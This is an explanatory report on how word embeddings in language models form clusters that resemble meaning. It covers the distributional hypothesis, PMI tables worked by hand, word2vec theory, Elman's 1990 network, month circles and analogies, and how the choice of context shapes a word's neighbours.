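# Meaning-like clusters of tokens in language models, and whether they are knowledge without symbols

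## Tokens, vectors, symbols and the distributional hypothesis

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. Each word or word-part in its vocabulary has its own list of numbers, and training adjusts these lists, along with the rest of the model, to improve the predictions. After training, words that people use in similar ways have similar lists. The list for "cat" is close to those for "dog" and "animal", and the list for "doctor" is close to the one for "hospital". A person looking at the lists can pick out groups that look like animals, foods or countries, even though nobody gave the model categories, definitions or facts about these things.

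Researchers disagree about what these groups are. They may be knowledge that a system holds without symbols, where older artificial intelligence would have stored a written rule, or they may be only a record of which words appear where. Deciding between these readings requires a few technical terms and a fairly exact idea of what a symbol would have added.

### From text to vectors

A language model works with tokens, which can be words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. A vocabulary might represent "cat" as one token and "oculist" as two, "ocul" and "ist". The model receives only an arbitrary index number for each token, so "cat" could be 9,246 or just as well 12.

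The index picks out a row in a table. That row is the token's static embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers, or equivalently a point in space) that stays the same wherever the token occurs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) calls these vectors "effectively the lexicon" of a large language model. The model's layers, its successive stages of computation, then add information from the surrounding text to produce a contextual embedding. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, use the example of "ape" in "the ape is eating the banana" and "the fighter went ape mode". The word has the same static embedding in both sentences but different contextual embeddings.

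To predict, the model needs a score for every token that could come next. It has one contextual vector for the whole text so far, call it h, and a second table with one vector u for each candidate token. The vector u is the token's unembedding. The score is the dot product h · u, the sum of the products of matching entries, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(h · u) / (sum of exp(h · v) over the unembeddings v of all tokens)

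After "I just took my cat to the", a good model's h has a large dot product with the unembedding of "vet" and a small one with that of "plate". So two tokens with nearly the same unembedding get nearly the same probability after any text.

Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are in direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from -1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In an invented example with two dimensions (real vectors have up to thousands), "cat" is (5, 1), "animal" is (4, 2) and "doctor" is (1, 5). The cosine similarity of "cat" and "animal" is 0.96, and that of "cat" and "doctor" is 0.38.

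K-means clustering sorts such points into groups. An analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and places k centres among the points. The procedure assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose k is 2 and the centres start on "cat" and "animal". The first round groups "doctor" and "hospital" with "animal", which moves that group's centre to about (2.3, 3.7). "Animal" is now nearer to the centre on "cat", so it joins that group, and the procedure ends with "cat" and "animal" in one group and "doctor" and "hospital" in the other. The output identifies the groups only by number, and any label such as "medicine" comes from the person who reads it.

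### The distributional hypothesis

The idea that such groups will follow meaning predates language models. In *Distributional Structure*, the American linguist Zellig Harris (1954) defined the distribution of a linguistic element as the sum of all its environments. An environment consists of the other elements that occur with it in an utterance, each in its position. Harris compared "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". As a collection of utterances grows, the first two occur in almost the same environments, except in unusual sentences such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor under a fancier name. "Lawyer" shares some of these environments but is rare in sentences about having one's eyes examined. Harris was interested in how often people produce such sentences about lawyers, not whether the sentences would be true. He concluded that how much words differ in meaning corresponds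 roughly to how much their environments differ.

Harris denied that the structure of language matches any independent structure of meaning one to one, and he did not think a list of a word's neighbours could fully define its meaning. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the oculist pair to Harris, doubted that anyone could establish distributional correlates of meaning at all.

Three years later the British linguist J.R. Firth supplied the slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". His example was "ass", which often appears with "you silly" and "don't be such a". Similarly, "cow" often appears with "milk" in ordinary English, while "tigress" does not. Firth called this habitual co-occurrence collocation, and it was only one of several levels at which he thought linguists should state meaning. Another was the context of situation, which included the people present,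 what they were doing, the objects around them and the effect of what they said. Brunila and LaViolette (2022) point out in *What company do words keep?* that writers on language technology routinely cite Harris and Firth together for a single theory, although Harris kept to linguistic form and Firth insisted on studying words in their setting. A model that learns from text alone gets Harris's kind of context, but gets Firth's only to the extent that the text describes the situation.

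Later researchers turned the idea into vectors, first with counts, often weighted by pointwise mutual information, and then with small predictive networks such as word2vec. *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (Lenci, 2008) states the hypothesis behind all of this work: the similarity in meaning between two expressions is a function of the similarity between the linguistic contexts in which they can appear. This wording leaves open whether meaning explains context or context explains meaning, and Lenci distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one.

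On the weak version, distribution is evidence of meaning. A word's meaning limits the contexts in which people use it, so an investigator can infer the meaning from those contexts. This is compatible with the view that words get their meaning by standing for things in the world. On the strong version, distribution helps to create meaning. Repeated encounters with a word leave a person with an abstract summary of its contexts, and this summary is at least part of what the word means to that person. Magnus Sahlgren, in the same journal issue, went further and argued that, on the assumptions of the distributional approach, distributional representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Lenci quotes, held that a semantics with no account of when sentences are true is not semantics, and anyone who agrees with him will reject those assumptions.

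Lenci's strong version is a hypothesis about human minds, and experiments on people could count against it. For a model that learns only from text, the causal part of the hypothesis is true by construction, since the distribution of tokens is all the information about words that training supplies. The open question is whether what the model learns deserves to be called meaning. The existence of clusters can't settle this, because the weak version predicts them just as well. If people's grasp of meaning shapes the contexts in which they use words, any method that groups words by context will tend to group them by meaning too.

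### What a symbolic entry contains

People can also connect "cat" with "animal" in a machine by writing the connection down. WordNet, a lexical database that psychologists at Princeton University began in 1985, groups words into numbered sets of synonyms and links the sets by named relations. In Open English Wordnet (2024), a version that volunteers maintain, "cat" shares the entry 02123649-n with "feline" and "felid". The entry has a definition and a handful of typed pointers to other entries. A "hypernym" pointer leads to a more general entry, which ConceptNet's *feline (n, animal)*, a page in a public network of word relations that draws on WordNet, gives as "carnivore". Three "hyponym" pointers lead to narrower entries. One of these is "true cat", which wordnet.dk's *cat* defines as a feline with thick soft fur and no ability to roar.

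From "carnivore" the chain climbs through placental mammal, mammal, vertebrate and chordate to "animal". A program can derive is-a(cat, animal) by following seven links up from "true cat" and applying one rule: if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. The statement therefore doesn't need its own line. Cyc, a project started in 1984 to write down general common sense, goes further. Its staff express facts as formulas in a language built on formal logic, and an inference program combines them.

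The two invented vectors, cat (5, 1) and animal (4, 2), have a cosine similarity of 0.96. The score is the same in either order, although is-a(cat, animal) is true and is-a(animal, cat) is false. "Doctor" and "hospital" also score 0.96, though a doctor is not a kind of hospital. Unlike the entry, the score doesn't specify the relation or its direction. If an editor had filed "cat" under "plant", another editor could find the mistake and correct it without changing anything else, but it is hard to say what would make 0.96 a mistake. ConceptNet's *cat (n)* also distinguishes the feline from the gossip and the woman, while a static embedding is one vector for every use of the word.

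These are all shortcomings of the cosine, which captures only part of the information in a set of vectors. The difference between two vectors also has a direction, which might carry what the cosine leaves out. Vectors also have an advantage over hypernym pointers, because closeness between vectors comes in degrees. A pointer is either present or absent, so it cannot by itself record that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. I would also be wary of overstating what the symbol itself contains.

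 The number 02123649-n is no nearer to any actual cat than (5, 1) is, and the definition attached to it consists of more words.

### Elman's network

Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave the first clear demonstration that a network could learn such groupings from prediction alone. Elman (1990) wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29. It used about fifteen templates, such as a human noun, a verb of eating and a food noun, and filled each slot at random with a suitable word, producing sentences like "woman smash plate". He joined the sentences into one stream of 27,354 words with no breaks between them.

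Each word entered the network as a string of 31 digits, all zeros except for a single 1 in a position unique to that word. Any two strings were equally far apart, so at the outset "cat" was no nearer to "dog" than to "smash". The network had 150 hidden units between input and output. At each step, these received the current word and a copy of their own previous state, which served as a memory of earlier words. The network's only task was to predict the next word. Because the generator chose at random among the possible next words, no network could have predicted them reliably. But after six passes through the stream, its outputs came close to the actual frequencies of the possible next words, with an average cosine of 0.916 between the two.

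Elman then froze the network, ran the stream through once more, and recorded the state of the hidden units at every word. He averaged the states for each of the 29 words and applied hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by linking the most similar items first and then linking the resulting groups. The tree had two main branches, verbs and nouns. The verbs divided by whether they always, sometimes or never took an object. The nouns divided into animates and inanimates. The animates divided into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Among the inanimates, foods and breakable things had their own branches.

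He then replaced "man" with "zog", a word new to the network, in a new set of sentences and ran them through the network without further training. "Zog" appeared in the tree where "man" had been.

Tony Plate, a fellow researcher, warned Elman that averaging alone might produce such a tree. The hidden states depend on the preceding words, and words of one class follow similar words, so their averages could be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by also clustering all the individual states. He found the same tree, and no occurrence of any word fell on another word's branch. This helps answer the objection, but running the same analysis on an untrained network would test it more directly, and the "zog" result still rests on averages. Elman had also built the classes into the sentence templates, so the network recovered a scheme he had put there. The experiment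 therefore shows that word order can carry such a scheme and that learning to predict can extract it, but it can't show that ordinary language carries one.

Evidence on that point came in 1991, when, as Contreras Kallens and Christiansen recount, Steven Finch and Nick Chater took 33 million words from internet newsgroups and clustered words by their neighbours. The clusters corresponded to parts of speech, and the proper nouns divided further into countries and personal names.

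### Clusters and categories

Elman acknowledged that "the content of the categories is not known to the network". He chose the labels on the tree, such as "animals" and "food", himself. His colleague Jay McClelland compared the network's task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

This report uses "pseudo-semantic cluster" as a neutral name for what Elman found and for its counterparts in present-day models. The term means a group of token vectors that matches a grouping by meaning, although the model was trained only on where tokens occur. "Pseudo" leaves open whether the match is real meaning or only closely resembles it.

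Martin Redington and Chater clustered words from recordings of adults talking to young children, and one cluster consisted of foods but included "playdough". Contreras Kallens and Christiansen explain that small children often eat playdough, so adults talk about it in much the same contexts as food. The cluster correctly reflects how the words are distributed, but it is wrong as a list of foods, because a category has a standard of membership, and playdough fails the standard for food however people talk about it. The first question about a cluster in a language model is therefore whether anything in the model serves as such a standard, so that a token could be in the cluster and still not belong. If something does, the cluster is a category, and it then makes sense to ask whether a model that places "cat" among the animals knows that a cat is an animal.

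## How counts of neighbouring words become clusters of vectors

Whether a cluster has a standard of membership depends partly on the information used to form it. The simplest models give each word one static embedding and learn only from co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear within a set distance of each other. An example with sixteen invented counts is enough to show how text becomes clusters.

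### A table worked by hand

Suppose someone goes through a collection of texts and counts how often each of four words appears near each of four others.

| | pet | fur | nurse | patient | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| dog | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| doctor | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| hospital | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| total | 21 | 19 | 18 | 22 | 80 |

Each row is already a vector, but raw counts make poor vectors. No count is below zero, so "cat" and "doctor" have a cosine similarity of 0.47 even though they favour opposite contexts. Real text makes this worse, because nearly every word often occurs near "the". The usual remedy is to compare each count with the count that chance would produce. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between them:

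PMI(w, c) = log [ (count of w with c × total of all counts) / (total for w × total for c) ]

"Cat" accounts for 20 of the 80 pairs, or a quarter, and "pet" occurs in 21. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, they would meet about 5.25 times. They meet 8 times, which is 1.52 times as often, and the natural logarithm of 1.52 is 0.42. "Cat" and "patient" meet twice where chance predicts 5.5 meetings, which gives a PMI of -1.01. The same calculation for every cell gives a new table:

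| | pet | fur | nurse | patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.42 | 0.52 | -0.81 | -1.01 |
| dog | 0.54 | 0.39 | -0.81 | -1.01 |
| doctor | -0.97 | -0.86 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| hospital | -0.97 | -0.86 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

The cosine similarity is now 0.99 for "cat" and "dog", 0.97 for "doctor" and "hospital", and -0.80 for "cat" and "doctor". K-means with two centres would separate the animal words from the medical words.

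The score depends only on the neighbouring words that "cat" and "dog" share, not on how often the two occur together, so they would score 0.99 even if no text in the collection mentioned both. "Doctor" and "hospital" score 0.97 because they also share neighbours, although they are related in a different way.

### The same table inside word2vec

Word2vec, a program from Google, arrives at similar vectors without building a table. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe the version that became standard, skip-gram with negative sampling. Every word has two vectors, one for its appearances as the central word and one for its appearances as a neighbour. The program moves through the text, and for each real pair of a word and a neighbour it draws k words at random to serve as false neighbours. It then adjusts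 the vectors slightly to increase this quantity:

log σ(w · c) + log σ(-w · c₁) + ... + log σ(-w · cₖ)

Here w is the central word's vector, c is the real neighbour's, and c₁ to cₖ are the false neighbours'. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so σ(w · c) serves as the model's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the text and not from the random draw. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 false neighbours were useful for small collections of text, and that 2 to 5 were enough for large ones.

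Nothing in this objective refers to similarity between words. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products would maximise it. Take "cat" and "pet" from the table, with one false neighbour for each real one. The pair turns up 8 times as a real pair and, on average, 5.25 times as a false one. The model has to give the same estimate every time, and the best one is the proportion of real cases, 8 out of 13.25, or 0.60. For σ(x) to equal 0.60, x must be 0.42, which is the PMI of "cat" and "pet". The general result is:

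w · c = PMI(w, c) - log k

The number of false neighbours, k, only shifts all the values by the same amount. With k = 5, the best dot product for "cat" and "pet" is 0.42 - 1.61, or -1.19. So a network trained to tell real neighbours from random ones is trained towards the same table that a person could fill in by counting. Levy and Goldberg also found that vectors from counts did about as well as word2vec vectors on two sets of human similarity ratings.

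The result holds only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others, and in practice they never do. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary, drawn from 1.5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, had 189,533 entries, but their vectors had at most 1,000 dimensions. The objective value word2vec reached was 6 to 7 percent worse than the best possible with 1,000 dimensions, and as much as 39 percent worse with 100.

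### Why fewer dimensions bring similar words together

This shortage of dimensions causes some of the clustering. Most of the variation in the small PMI table follows one pattern, in which a word is either high on "pet" and "fur" and low on "nurse" and "patient", or the reverse. One number per word can record how strongly the word follows this pattern and in which direction. The best-fitting numbers are about 1.38 for "cat" and "dog", -1.38 for "doctor" and -1.37 for "hospital". These four numbers account for 89 percent of the table, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Adding a second number, about 0.45 for every word, brings the total to 99 percent. It reflects how much the negative entries in each row outweigh the positive ones.

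The remaining 1 percent consists of small differences in association, such as "hospital" being more closely associated with "patient" than with "nurse". Only these differences separated the words within each pair. With only two numbers per word, the cosine similarity rises from 0.97 to 1.00 for both "doctor" and "hospital" and for "cat" and "dog", while it stays at -0.80 for "cat" and "doctor".

The same thing happens when a few hundred dimensions have to describe many thousands of rows. Training favours dimensions that capture patterns common to many words, because these reduce the error in many rows at once, whereas a dimension for one word's peculiarity improves only one row. Words with similar rows follow the common patterns to a similar degree, and their vectors leave out most of what sets them apart. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) describes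 a word2vec vector as a projection of the word's row of PMI values into fewer dimensions.

### Learning one direction at a time

Levy and Goldberg's formula gives the target but doesn't determine which compressed version of it training will find. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) found that the version with the smallest total squared error is a poor match for what word2vec learns. They tested vectors on analogies, such as finding the word that stands to "king" as "woman" stands to "man". Word2vec's vectors got 68.0 percent right, and the least-squares version of the PMI table got 8.4 percent. The least-squares version does badly because of pairs of words that rarely appear near each other. As a pair's count approaches zero, its PMI falls towards minus infinity, and a least-squares method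 uses up its few dimensions on these huge negative values.

The researchers replaced word2vec's objective with an approximation that they could solve exactly, using one vector per word and giving all pairs equal weight. The target of this simpler model is a table called M*:

M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) - P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j co-occur, and P(i)P(j) is the probability expected by chance. For pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, M* is almost the same as PMI, and "cat" and "pet" would score 0.42 on either. For a pair that never co-occurs, M* is -2, while PMI is minus infinity.

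M* is a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. It can be written as a sum of patterns, called eigenvectors, each of which assigns one number to every word. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. The entry for two words is the product of their numbers and the eigenvalue, added up over all the patterns. Karkada and colleagues proved that the best vectors with d dimensions use the d patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues. A word's coordinate in each dimension is its number in that pattern times the square root of the eigenvalue.

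These patterns emerge during training roughly in order of eigenvalue, largest first. All the vectors start close to zero. The first pattern grows slowly, then quickly, and levels off while the others are still negligible. A pattern with half the eigenvalue takes about twice as long to emerge. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as giving the vectors fewer dimensions.

When word2vec was trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the words closest to its first direction were names, such as "jones", "scott" and "frank". Those closest to the second included "government", "council" and "national", and those closest to the third included "adjacent", "located" and "built". The researchers interpreted these directions as biography, government and geography, all common topics on Wikipedia. The eleventh was military, with "combat", "enemy" and "artillery". By the hundredth,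 the closest words were "il", "northern", "di", "worker" and "laid", which have no obvious theme.

Vectors computed from M* without training got 66.3 percent of the analogies right, compared with 68.0 percent for word2vec. This is good evidence that the approximation keeps most of what matters. Weighting all pairs equally is still an idealisation, and the researchers do not know which compressed version training finds for arbitrary weights. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same account to words that form a tree, where each added dimension contributes a finer pattern.

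### Shared attributes and parallel differences

The analogy test relies on a property that goes beyond closeness. Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid", added the one for "France", and found that the closest word to the result was "Paris". So the step from a country to its capital is roughly the same for both countries. (In scoring their analogy test, they left the three words of the question out of the search, which makes it easier.)

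*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains these parallel steps with a simplified model of language. In the model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is royal and whether it is female. Each attribute multiplies the chance that two words co-occur by a factor that depends on that attribute alone.

Suppose that "dress" appears twice as often near a female word as near a male word that is otherwise the same. Because PMI is a logarithm, the PMI of "queen" with "dress" is higher than that of "king" by log 2, or 0.69. The difference between "woman" and "man" is also 0.69, since being royal adds the same amount for "queen" and "king" and so cancels out. The two pairs also have equal differences for every other context word, though the size of the difference varies from word to word. The row for "queen" minus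 the row for "king" therefore equals the row for "woman" minus the row for "man". In the model, vectors built from PMI satisfy the same equality exactly, provided that they have at least as many dimensions as there are attributes.

The direction of the difference between two word vectors can capture some of what cosine similarity leaves out. The difference vector from "king" to "queen" points the opposite way from the one from "queen" to "king", while the cosine similarity is the same in either order.

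The parallel steps also remain when the counts that seem most relevant to them are deleted. Korchinski and colleagues took co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and removed those between the two words of each pair in a relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". Accuracy on the analogies hardly fell, which their model explains. Eight attributes give 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 entries, and deleting the pairs for one attribute changes only 256 of those entries. The pattern for "female" also depends on all the others. In a version with twelve attributes, analogies still worked well after the researchers discarded 85 percent of the words at random and added noise to the counts.

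Real words fit the model less closely. When Karkada and colleagues examined sets of about thirty pairs, such as "went" and "going", the differences between the paired words' vectors behaved like random vectors with one shared direction added. That direction came mainly from a few of the largest patterns in M*. For "went" and "going", many of these patterns related to history or change over time. Adding dimensions made the shared direction clearer at first, but later dimensions added mostly noise. Korchinski and colleagues also point out that their model does not cover words with several senses, such as "bank", or attributes that form a hierarchy.

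### Months, places and deleted counts

Many attributes are positions on a scale or a map rather than yes-or-no properties. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to these attributes in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Suppose the rate at which two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. January and February would then have the same score as November and December, and each month's row in the table would be the previous month's row shifted by one place.

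The patterns in such a table are always waves. For month number m, the two largest are usually cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which complete one cycle a year, and smaller patterns complete two or more. Plotting the two largest against each other puts the twelve months on a circle in calendar order. Historical years don't wrap around, so by similar reasoning they form an open curve. For US states, the largest patterns vary gradually across the map.

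Months in real text come close to meeting the assumption. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested it on 17 million words from Wikipedia. Distance in the calendar accounted for 87 percent of the variation in the months' co-occurrence scores. In the resulting vectors, the typical angle between one month and the next was 31 degrees; months spaced evenly around a circle would be 30 degrees apart.

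The circle might seem to come from sentences that mention two months together. To test this, Karkada and colleagues took a table for 25,000 words and set every entry between two months to the level of chance. The table then held no direct information that January belongs nearer to February than to July. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and the dot products between months came close to the values that the researchers had deleted. ("May" was left out of the fit, because it is also a verb.)

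Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The time of year affects so much of the vocabulary that it produces patterns with large eigenvalues, and changing 144 of the 625 million entries barely affects them. The researchers supported this with a much smaller table of only the months and ten strongly seasonal words. The calendar order came back even with the entries between months at chance level. It did not come back when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

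This recovery depended on compression, because vectors with a dimension for every word would largely have reproduced the altered table, including its gaps. Using fewer dimensions meant that the vectors had to be based on patterns across the whole vocabulary, and those patterns filled the gaps. The position of "January" therefore depends on many words and is not stored in any single entry. In WordNet, by contrast, deleting one pointer above "cat" breaks the chain to "animal".

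The same circle of months appears inside Gemma 2 2B, a full language model, and other researchers have found hues arranged as a colour wheel. Karkada and colleagues call this "a form of perceptual grounding". Their experiments support a narrower claim, that people who live through the seasons write texts that reflect the calendar, and compression can recover its shape from those texts. A circle also does not prove that a model represents a continuous quantity. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the circle of weekdays in the language model Llama-3.1-8B behaves more like seven separate states. They found no sign that the positions between these states represent times between the days.

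### Where the process breaks down

PMI is unreliable for rare words because it doesn't reflect how much evidence there is. In a sample of a million word pairs, a word that occurs once, next to a context word that occurs ten times, has a PMI with it of log 100,000, or 11.5. Two words that occur a thousand times each and occur together a hundred times have a PMI of only 4.6, though the evidence for a connection is far better. Word2vec reduces the problem because its training gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs than to errors on rare ones. Levy and Goldberg suspected that this helps explain word2vec's advantage over count-based vectors on grammatical analogies.

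A phrase's nearest neighbour can be unrelated to it in meaning. When Mikolov and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of some infrequent phrases, a model trained with negative sampling placed "Vasco de Gama" next to Lingsugur, a town in southern India, and the astronaut Alan Bean next to "Rebbeca Naomi". A model with a different training objective correctly placed Bean next to "moonwalker". It placed da Gama next to "Italian explorer", which is nearly right, since he was a Portuguese explorer.

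Another difficulty is that two words may never occur together either because they don't belong together or because the collection is too small. A common solution is to replace every negative PMI value with zero. Levy and Goldberg's psychological reason for this is that people easily connect Canada with snow, but it rarely occurs to them that Canada does not go with deserts. In the table above, this change leaves "cat" and "dog" at 0.96 and "doctor" and "hospital" at 0.86, but moves "cat" and "doctor" from -0.80 to 0. The clusters remain, but the vectors no longer show that words from one group occur in the other group's contexts less often than chance would predict.

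Very frequent words need correcting too, because finding "the" near "France" is far less informative than finding "Paris" there. Mikolov and colleagues had their program skip most occurrences of common words. Under their formula, a word that makes up 5 percent of the text keeps only about 1.4 percent of its occurrences. They chose the formula because it worked, and it made training two to ten times faster and improved the vectors of rarer words. They also drew false neighbours in proportion to each word's frequency raised to the power of three quarters, again because this gave better results. Good clusters depend on the engineers' choices as well as on the text. Levy and Goldberg found that the vectors closest to the mathematical optimum were sometimes much worse at linguistic tasks. On the grammatical analogies, those vectors scored at most 47 percent, while word2vec's scored 63 percent.

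Uneven subject matter in the training text also distorts the arrangement of the vectors. In the vectors that Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, the curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years. Storan and colleagues note that most families of words lack a regular structure like the calendar's.

Even where the structure exists, other senses of the words can hide it. In the researchers' 17 million words of general text, the co-occurrence of star and constellation names had almost no correlation (0.01) with the positions of the objects in the sky, because the names mostly appeared in other senses. In four stargazing guides totalling 131,000 tokens, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. The researchers picked these four out of 24 astronomy books because they showed a correlation, so the figures overstate how easily it appears.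 Still, the comparison shows that a small amount of text on the right subject can reveal a structure that is hidden in a hundred times as much general text.

A model that uses context can separate such senses. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt to Gemma 2 2B makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a more regular circle with each stage of processing.

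## Words of the same kind and words of the same scene

In the worked table, "cat" and "dog" had a cosine similarity of 0.99, and "doctor" and "hospital" had a similarity of 0.97. The scores are almost equal, but the relations differ. Cats and dogs are the same kind of thing, and their names can often replace each other. For example, "I took my cat to the vet" still makes sense with "dog" in place of "cat". Doctors and hospitals belong to the same scene, but "the hospital has 300 beds" makes no sense with "doctor" in place of "hospital". Psychologists call the first relation taxonomic and the second thematic.

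Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also get high scores, and so do a class and its member, such as "animal" and "cat". These relations are taxonomic too, since hot and cold are both temperatures. A cluster formed by cosine similarity can mix all four relations, so closeness alone doesn't determine what would count as a mistake in it. "Hospital" would be an error in a list of medical staff but not in a list of medical words.

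### Direct and shared contexts

Two words can be connected in a text because they occur near each other, or because they occur near the same other words. Word2vec gives each word a central vector and a neighbour vector, so these two connections can be measured separately. The dot product of the central vector for "cat" and the neighbour vector for "pet" measures direct co-occurrence, while the cosine similarity of the central vectors for "cat" and "dog" measures how similar their contexts are.

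Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) explain in *SimLex-999* that training moves each word's central vector towards the neighbour vectors of the words around it. The central vectors of "doctor" and "hospital" both move towards the neighbour vector of "patient", so they move closer together, although training never compares them.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, compared a word's central vector with other central vectors and with context vectors from the same set. For "Hogwarts", the school of magic in the Harry Potter books, the closest central vectors were those of other schools, many of them also fictional. The context vectors with the highest dot products stood for phrases such as "students at" and "educated at". For "Turing", the closest central vectors were those of other scientists, and the top contexts included "machine", "test" and "theorem". The first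 comparison found words that could replace the original because they share its contexts, while the second found words that occur with it.

The division is this clean only because Levy and Goldberg defined contexts by grammar. When a word's contexts are simply the words near it, words of the same scene share contexts too. In "the doctor drove back to the hospital", if a context is any word within five places, both nouns have "drove", "back", "to" and "the" as contexts. If the limit is two places, "doctor" has "the", "drove" and "back", while "hospital" has "to" and "the". They then share only "the", which occurs near almost every noun.

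A language model also has two tables, its static embeddings and its unembeddings. But its layers come between them, so the dot product of one token's static embedding with another's unembedding is only a rough guide to how likely the second is to follow the first.

### How the choice of context changes the neighbours

Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on English Wikipedia with three definitions of context: words within five places, words within two places, and words that a parser had linked grammatically. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a window of two places around "discovers" takes in "Australian" and misses "telescope". The parser links "discovers" to "scientist" as its subject, to "star" as its object and to "telescope" through "with". Because the links have labels, "scientist" and "star" no longer count "discovers" as the same context. The choice changed the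 five nearest neighbours of many words:

| | within five places | within two places | grammatical links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | Dumbledore, Hallows, Half-Blood, Malfoy, Snape | Evernight, Sunnydale, garderobe, Blandings, Collinwood | Sunnydale, Collinwood, CalArts, Greendale, Millfield |
| Florida | Gainesville, Fla, Jacksonville, Tampa, Lauderdale | Fla, Alabama, Gainesville, Tallahassee, Texas | Texas, Louisiana, Georgia, California, Carolina |

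With the wide window, the words nearest Hogwarts are its staff, pupils and book titles, and the words nearest Florida are its cities. With grammatical links, the nearest words are other schools and other states. For other words the neighbours hardly changed, and Batman was near other superheroes under all three definitions. The grammatical vectors did far worse on analogies. They also depend on more than the text, because a parser of this type learns from sentences that linguists have annotated.

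Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings*, went further and gave each word a separate vector for each grammatical role. "Bank" as the first part of a compound, as in "bank loan", had neighbours such as "mortgage" and "insurance". In phrases such as "on the bank", its neighbours included "estuary" and "valley". "Face" as the object of a verb was near "eye" and "nose", while the verb "face" was near "confront" and "overcome". The researchers chose these examples by hand from 30 ambiguous words, but the pattern also held across a larger vocabulary, where a word's ten nearest neighbours in one role overlapped little with its ten nearest in another. So "bank" has no single correct list of neighbours, because the list depends on how context is defined.

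### Opposites

The same study found that "hard" is close to both "tough" and "soft" when it comes before a noun, and to both "difficult" and "easy" in sentences about how hard it is to do something. Taking grammar into account cannot remove opposites from a word's neighbours, because opposites fit the same grammatical positions. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates this with "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". One remedy, applied after training, is counter-fitting, which pushes opposites apart and pulls synonyms together but needs a ready-made list of both.

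Vectors for whole sentences have a similar weakness. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) reports that replacing a word in a sentence with its opposite moved the vector less than the researchers had expected in every model they compared. They suspected that the words the two sentences shared outweighed the one that differed.

Models can distinguish opposites from synonyms. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) took 1,000 pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, added 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put them all into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected". They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to identify the relation. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe recognised 98 percent of the opposites and 74 percent of the synonyms.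 Guessing among the five options would get 20 percent.

Opposites were the easiest relation for the probe to identify, although cosine similarity fails to distinguish them from synonyms. Cosine similarity adds up agreement over all dimensions, so a difference in a few of them barely lowers the score, whereas a classifier can learn to give those few more weight. The probe also used vectors that the model had computed with both words in its input, an advantage that static embeddings don't offer.

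### Rating similarity and relatedness

Researchers check such vectors against human judgement by having people rate pairs of words, then comparing the ranking from those ratings with the ranking by cosine similarity. They usually measure agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs from 2002, mixed similarity with relatedness. Its instructions asked raters to score similarity but defined the top of the scale as "very closely related", and they told raters to treat opposites as similar. "Coffee" and "cup" scored 6.8 out of 10, more than "car" and "train". When Hill and colleagues had 100 new people rate the same pairs under stricter instructions, the average score fell from 5.91 to 4.07.

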